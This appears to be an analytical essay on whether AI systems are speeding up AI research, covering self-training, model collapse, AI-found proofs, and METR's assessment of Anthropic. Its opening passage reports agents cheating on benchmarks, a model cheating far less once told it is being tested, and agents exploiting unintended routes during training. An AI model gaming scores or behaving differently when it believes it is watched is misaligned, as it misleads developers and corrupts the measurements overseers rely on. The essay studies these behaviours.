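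The recent improvement has several possible causes. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages results from 25 scenarios, still found large differences between models in November 2026. Agents cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

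Low cheating rates may also mean that a model recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. The result comes from a single task environment, and the author calls it very tentative.

When closing loopholes, Luo and colleagues found in three repairs that blocking a known trick could leave the same hidden information accessible by another route. They had to run fresh agents against each repaired task and audit the new passes. No attempt got round the final repairs. They also cite a report by DeepSeek that its agents looked for answers through unintended routes during training, when a gamed score shapes the model as well as misleading its developers. A process without people would have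 to find and close loopholes itself, using another score that may also have loopholes.

### Judging better than producing

A language model can write several answers, rate them, and train on the ones it rates highly. This helps only to the extent that the model is better at judging answers than at producing them, a margin researchers call the generation–verification gap.

Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly. It then reviews its answers and accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are right, a gap of about 17 points over its original accuracy, and training on them could raise the model's accuracy to 67 per cent. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, only half of the accepted answers would be right, and training on them would not improve its accuracy.

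If its judgement stayed equally accurate, a second round would bring it to 80 per cent and a third to 89. In practice the gap tends to close, because the mistakes that survive a round are the ones the model rates as correct. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several families of models and found that gains from repeated rounds stopped after two or three, while the models' answers became less varied. The models gained almost nothing on factual questions, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can't identify the correct answer either.

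The same experiments give some support to the idea of self-amplifying growth. One measure of the gap rose steadily with the computation used to pre-train a model, so stronger models gained more from judging their own outputs. But each model still stopped improving within a few rounds, and further gains required a bigger pre-training run.

### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own output gets worse if nothing judges that output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and continued for several generations. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours when given a prompt about medieval architecture.

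Rare things disappear from the data first. If a word appears on average once in a thousand sentences, a sample of a thousand sentences has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the word is unlikely to produce it, so the next sample will probably lack it too. Each model also makes errors in representing its data, which add to the drift from the original.

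Small changes to the procedure prevent most of the damage. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data, the models declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data in every round and adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model they could solve exactly, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times the first-round error. With accumulation, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., reaching about 1.55 times the first-round error after ten rounds and never exceeding 1.65 times. Their language models got worse with replacement but not with accumulation.

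*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that using a checker to select generated data before training on it could prevent model collapse, even when the checker made mistakes.

Collapse is therefore a weak objection to self-play in games or to systems such as Absolute Zero, which run code to check their answers, because every finished game or executed program adds information that the model did not make up. The objection is stronger against a system that would replace human text with only its own text. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues more generally that we may be running out of outside confirmation that text is true, though not of text itself.

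### Exact scores and the mathematics of 2026

A proof checker rejects any argument with a gap, however convincing the argument looks. This corresponds to β = 0 in the overoptimisation curve, so more search never makes the selected result worse.

An exact checker also makes huge numbers of attempts worthwhile. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 produces a correct proof. Out of 10,000 attempts, an exact checker will pass only the correct one. A judge that wrongly accepts just 1 per cent of bad proofs will also pass about a hundred bad ones, and somebody then has to read them all. Ten times as many attempts would mean ten times as much reading.

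OpenAI used search on this scale for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found a solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. If every agent worked throughout, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years for a single agent. Working in parallel saved that time, but it would be of little use if people had to check the agents' results by hand.

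Human ideas may have shortened the search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, about ten weeks after the agents' proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result, that the speeds can become infinite without any outside force. Terence Tao described their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

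OpenAI's October batch gives a better idea of how widely the method works. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9 per cent. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The other 400 or so had to be checked in slower ways. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the company withdrew the three over a sign error.

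These results leave little doubt that AI systems can now do some very hard verifiable work far faster than people. They are weaker evidence on whether the systems themselves are improving faster. A finished model produced the proofs, and finding them did not change the model. The proofs could contribute to further growth if a later model trained on them, as AlphaProof did with its own checked proofs, or if the mathematics led to better training algorithms. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model given more human framing, and people had collected the problems.

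Even in mathematics, the exact score measures only part of the goal. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving these problems is only a proxy for understanding. A proof checker can show that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving or that anyone has learned from it.

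### The Goodhart Singularity

Most valuable work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so a system could become superhuman at everything a program can check without becoming much better at running a company or designing a useful drone. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this would happen to AI systems that improved themselves inside a data centre. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would quickly follow.

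His argument starts from the premise that AI systems get good at what they can practise. AI companies build much of that practice by hand. Mechanize, which supplies training environments, says each one takes an engineer about a week to build and fixes one observed failing. For most jobs, companies have plenty of writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work.

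He adds that learning from less data would not help where the relevant data do not exist. Simulation would not help either, because automated researchers could not tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar task was any good. Some information does not exist until people act, so even a perfect reasoner could not work it out in advance. For example, nobody knows what customers will buy until someone offers it to them. The system would therefore get better at its own tests and only appear to approach superintelligence. Real progress would come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow.

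Reed calls his essay bombastic and parts of it a guess, and some steps are stronger than others. The point about customers is hard to answer for business and politics, but applies much less to chemistry or engineering, where physical laws do not depend on customers. The step about missing data, as it stands, would also rule out people learning new jobs, since they too start without a record of how to do them and learn as they work. Reed considers whether automated researchers might invent an equally good method of learning on the job, and replies that they could not compare such methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on. That is the weakest step, because a learning method can be shown to work on many kinds of unfamiliar problems with checkable answers. DiscoRL's learned rule worked well on unfamiliar games but did worse in Gaspard's test under different conditions, so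 Reed's doubt has some basis.

His argument also assumes an isolated data centre, but AI companies already sell their models for all sorts of work and can learn from the results where customers allow it. That weakens his conclusion about the timing but confirms his claim that progress depends on real-world feedback. It also means that customers' pace partly limits how fast AI can improve. Ding and Wang also expect progress to depend on such feedback, and propose commercial platforms as the best source. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms. They note that the feedback can be unreliable. If each of six steps in a purchase gets a correct response 90 per cent of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53 per cent of the time.

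### Tests of open-ended research

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but object that most evaluations of that automation use tasks where success is easy to check.

Their evidence on open-ended research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study in which all three took part. The study tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

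The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

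The agents also used AI tools to review their drafts dozens of times, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to run a different experiment. This generation–verification gap leaves room for improvement, but only if the system can turn criticism into a better plan.

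Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. But two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. The study is decent evidence that a wide gap existed in mid-2026, but showing that the gap was growing would require the same test on models from different dates. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study on more papers with newer models.

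### Evidence of transfer

The best reply to Reed and to Kapoor and colleagues is that a system needn't practise every task, because skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to others. Absolute Zero, for example, practised only on short programs but also improved at mathematics.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this more broadly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Of the more than 20 open reasoning models they evaluated, most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained versions of one model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. The version that imitated worked solutions tended to lose general abilities, while the one that used reinforcement learning, with correct answers as the score, also got better at other kinds of task.

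This supports the claim, because practice on an exact score carried over to other tasks, and did so better than imitation. However, most of those tasks also had answers that a program could mark, so the experiment is better evidence of transfer between subjects than of transfer to work that nobody can score.

Agents can also do some messier work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. A person had to intervene once, after the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials, but this was avoidable. The task involved dealing with Apple's procedures as well as writing code. However, it had a definite end point, approval by Apple, and the experiment did not test which part of the agent's training had prepared it for the task.

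A direct test would train two copies of a model with equal computation, giving one much more practice on verifiable tasks, and have experts judge open-ended research from both without knowing which model produced it. Until someone does this at the scale of frontier models, the speed of progress in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to the speed in other fields.

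## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI research includes tasks that a program can check, such as making training code run faster, and decisions that nobody can score in advance, such as which idea to test next. AI companies have records of how fast their research is moving overall but rarely show them to outsiders. In 2026 Anthropic gave unusually wide access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models.

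### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to those models, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

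Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

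| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. It also relies on one assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

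METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 may be too low. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, so they can measure little further improvement.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

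Outsiders can check the index, but it is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling, so they have to trust METR's judgement that the speed-up is about twofold. There is some reason to trust it, since METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed its conflicts of interest, including that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Still, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can repeat the analysis.

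### A jump or a steeper trend

A year of faster progress could reflect either a sustained increase in the rate of progress or a one-off gain. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models, in spring 2026, and a single large step could raise the average for the whole year.

The forum writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. After one year, the faster trend is 14 points ahead of the old one. A single jump of 14 points followed by the old trend would give the same lead. Distinguishing the two requires results from the next year's models, when the lead would be 28 points if the faster trend had continued but still 14 if there had been a single jump.

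Anthropic's unreleased models help show whether progress jumped once or has been faster ever since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but thinks that the internal models rule this out. METR also found a lasting change more plausible after seeing the newer internal models. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look larger.

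Anthropic's example of acceleration is less convincing. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company says the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months before. It illustrates this with three of its models, which managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. Task length therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. These three models suggest that growth slowed, though the general trend may well have sped up.

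### How much of it was AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that some experiments were never run before because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI the staff now test far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

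Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different possibility. Training compute does not include the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, each of them has more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research:

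software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain, measured in logarithms. Applying this to METR's 80 per cent gives AI a share of about 44 per cent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives to buy compute, not on purchase records. One could also credit AI with the gain from the extra compute, since Anthropic would not have wanted that compute otherwise. But separating the two contributions matters a great deal for anyone asking whether research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips.

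Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's finding implies about self-amplifying growth. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he argues that progress has doubled without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest versions of the compute bottleneck but not a bottleneck that appears later. This argument assumes that labour accelerated while compute did not. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the doubling is weaker evidence on whether labour can replace compute.

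Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had expected, but that an explosion afterwards "still could go either way". According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks has been redacted.

### What Anthropic had told the public

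In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

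In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy describes progress as dramatically accelerated if it is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met this condition. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

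A threshold of two is hard to apply when the available methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Whether Anthropic crossed it in July, in October or not at all depends more on the choice of analysis than on any event inside the company.

### From faster models to faster researchers

If models improve twice as fast, the people and AI systems doing the research must have sped up by more than that. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps.

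Cotra starts from effective compute. Suppose a fraction s of its past growth came from software and the rest from more chips, and the supply of chips keeps growing at the old rate. Software then has to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast. That factor is 2.5 if software provided two thirds of past growth, and 3 if it provided half. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

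The second step uses the speed-up in software progress to estimate the increase in research labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute has not grown faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. The result is sensitive to the weight given to labour.

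| Weight of labour in research | Labour needed if software improves 2 times as fast | Labour needed if software improves 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's value) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's value) | 4 | 9 |
| One third | 8 | 27 |

If labour could not replace experiments at all, no amount of labour would be enough. If experiment compute grew as fast as labour, as Tadepalli suspects, both would need to grow only two- or threefold.

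In the last step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at the new speed. She thinks that after several months the necessary speed-up in labour may be about 10. With β = 0.5, the made-up value in the worked example of the growth models, one extra doubling of software efficiency lowers the growth rate by a factor of 1.4, and labour has to double to make up for it. That would raise the necessary speed-up from 4 to 9 to a range of 8 to 18. Two extra doublings would raise it to 16 to 36, so the figure of 10 is very rough, as Cotra says.

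She means a tenfold increase in speed, as if each researcher could do ten days of work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, partly because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 in October, which Cotra finds encouraging for her estimate of 10. But that number came from informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The agreement between 10 and 12 could easily be a coincidence.

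### Eight times as much code

Records of what people produce avoid some of the problems of asking them how productive they feel. In its June article, Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

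Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what an eightfold rise in code might imply for research as a whole. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussion:

research output ∝ √code × √other work

If AI doesn't help with the other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if code and other work can replace each other more or less easily than it assumes, because researchers change how they spend their time when coding gets faster, and the total amount of code already reflects that choice.

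Suppose every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers used to spend half their time on each. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code means either that the proportions are flexible or that most of the new code isn't needed.

Kwa considers the second possibility too. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten programmers wrote an estimated 1.8 or so times as many lines of code (between 1.2 and 2.6) on tasks where they could use AI. People also build things they would not have bothered with before, and the last row of the table uses an invented figure for this.

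| Assumption about the new code | Increase in equivalent code | Researchers' speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8 | 2.8 |
| 1.8 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| The same, and half of what remains is worthless | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, from coding alone. Cotra's 10 is much higher, but it refers to a date several months later and to all research work, so the two figures don't directly conflict. In Greenblatt's model, a speed-up of 2.8 makes software progress 1.8 times as fast. If software provides half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress is then about 1.4 times as fast. This matches METR's figure with all developers included, but the calculations cover different periods and have little in common.

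More recent figures show AI use rising quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure delegated work and spending, not improvement in the models, which could be slight even if spending on agents rose sevenfold.

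### No acceleration at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind examined similar data in October and found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

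In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). By this he meant AI that helps to build its successors.

The two statements may describe different months. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, so something may have changed after it collected the data. But more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can split the same improvement across more releases.

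Both statements could also be true of the same period. Even steady progress needs growing research effort, which companies used to supply mainly by hiring people and buying chips. AI could now be supplying much of the added effort, and so be a major factor in every new model, even though the index rises no faster than before.

The October finding is the stronger evidence of the two, because it came from a measurement and went against what an AI company might like to announce. It also makes METR's result harder to generalise. Two leading laboratories with AI writing most of their code got different results, so a high share of AI-written code is not enough to accelerate progress. Anthropic may use AI better, or Google DeepMind may have started from a faster baseline. The two companies also used different indices, and nobody has scored both sets of internal models on the same index.

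### Human-framed research, done faster

METR's estimate, even if exactly right, measures how much AI speeds up research framed by humans. The models that sped up Anthropic's work learned from human text. They write code in languages that people designed, to test ideas that mostly come from people, and people judge the results by benchmarks that other people wrote. An Anthropic employee quoted in the June article said that currently "humans have ideas", and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life".

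This is evidence against one version of the claim, that human framing is the main limit on AI progress, because a company can apparently double its rate of progress with nearly all of that framing in place. It doesn't show whether removing the framing would speed up progress further.

Removing human labour from AI research is also different from removing human assumptions. An agent could run a whole project without help and still try only ideas from published papers. DiscoRL's update rule was learned, but people designed and ran the procedure that produced it. Most of the companies' figures track the removal of human labour. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once people only review code, and AI could ease that bottleneck too while still relying on human assumptions.

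A few of Anthropic's experiments come closer to the question. For each new model, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. People set only the goal and the scoring, and the model chooses its methods. But the average speed-up grew about 17-fold in eleven months, while the pace of Anthropic's overall progress roughly doubled. Success on a well-defined part of research evidently carries over only slightly to research as a whole.

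In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models. The agents also had roughly ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from better ideas and how much from more attempts.

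Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unproductive direction. It asked various models what they would have done next, and a version of Claude that knew how each session ended compared their suggestions with the human choice. The best model's suggestion won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic warns that this isn't a fair contest, because it selected moments where the person had chosen badly. The rise is still informative, since the human choices stayed the same while the models changed. But the judge rewarded getting to the researcher's destination sooner, so a model that proposed investigating something else entirely would probably have lost.

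The simplest way for companies to distinguish the two explanations would be to record where each improvement came from. For every change to the training method that goes into a production model, they could note how much it raised effective compute and whether the idea came from a person, from an AI system recombining published work, or from an automated search that nobody had steered. If the claim is right, unsteered search should account for a growing share of the total gain. Anthropic's figure for work that Claude "leads" provides some of this information, but it counts tasks, and one important change to a training method can matter more than a thousand routine fixes.

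An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign research problems to two groups of the same AI agents, with equal compute and the same final score. Researchers would choose the directions for one group and approve its methods, while the other group would get only the score. The company would then need to build each group's improvements into the agents and repeat the process several times, because it could not tell a one-off gain from a faster rate after a single round. It would also have to test whether the improvements still worked at full scale and whether they helped on open-ended work that was not part of the score. This would be expensive because results from individual research projects vary enormously, so each group would need many projects.

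Some of the necessary data probably exists already. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic would not let it publish, and Anthropic must know how much compute it uses for experiments. Those two sets of figures would settle the disagreement between Tadepalli and METR about what AI contributed, even if they contained no information about human framing.

### Forecasts that were too low

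METR's estimate surprised many people who study AI progress professionally. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that AI would speed up research engineering by about 2 times by early 2027. Kwa thinks Anthropic had probably already passed that level in mid-2026.

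The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting rapid progress, also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent in their most aggressive forecast. They all now expect AI that outperforms a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Patel, who earlier in the year thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030.

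These changes of mind are not independent evidence of acceleration, because METR's assessment was a major reason for them. The forecasters' earlier views may also turn out to be less wrong than they now think. METR would not have been surprised by a value of 1.3, which is the top of Greenblatt's range.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd made a broader comparison that doesn't depend on METR, scoring 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd calculates that the two companies passed $100 billion by July.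 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but models reached 94 per cent in September.

The order of the groups suggests that people closer to the work predicted it better. Company leaders could see unreleased models and internal trends that superforecasters could not. This also fits Mowshowitz's point that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the internal models are added to the graph. Outsiders looking at public releases in early 2026 were missing the most recent part of the trend.

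But company leaders have reasons to be optimistic whatever their data show, and when almost everyone guesses too low, the most optimistic group will look the best informed. FrontierMath scores are also public, so Todd could follow each new result as it came out, and a lack of internal data can explain only part of his 62-point miss. He probably also expected progress to continue at about its past pace, which is usually a sensible assumption but was wrong here.

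Internal access doesn't always lead to a higher estimate. Google DeepMind had all of its own data and found no significant speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed to their company's speed-up. Judging a system in human concepts is a separate limitation from lacking internal access. METR had months of access and still measured progress with benchmarks that people had written. If a model had developed useful abilities that none of those benchmarks tested, neither the employees nor METR would have seen them in the index.
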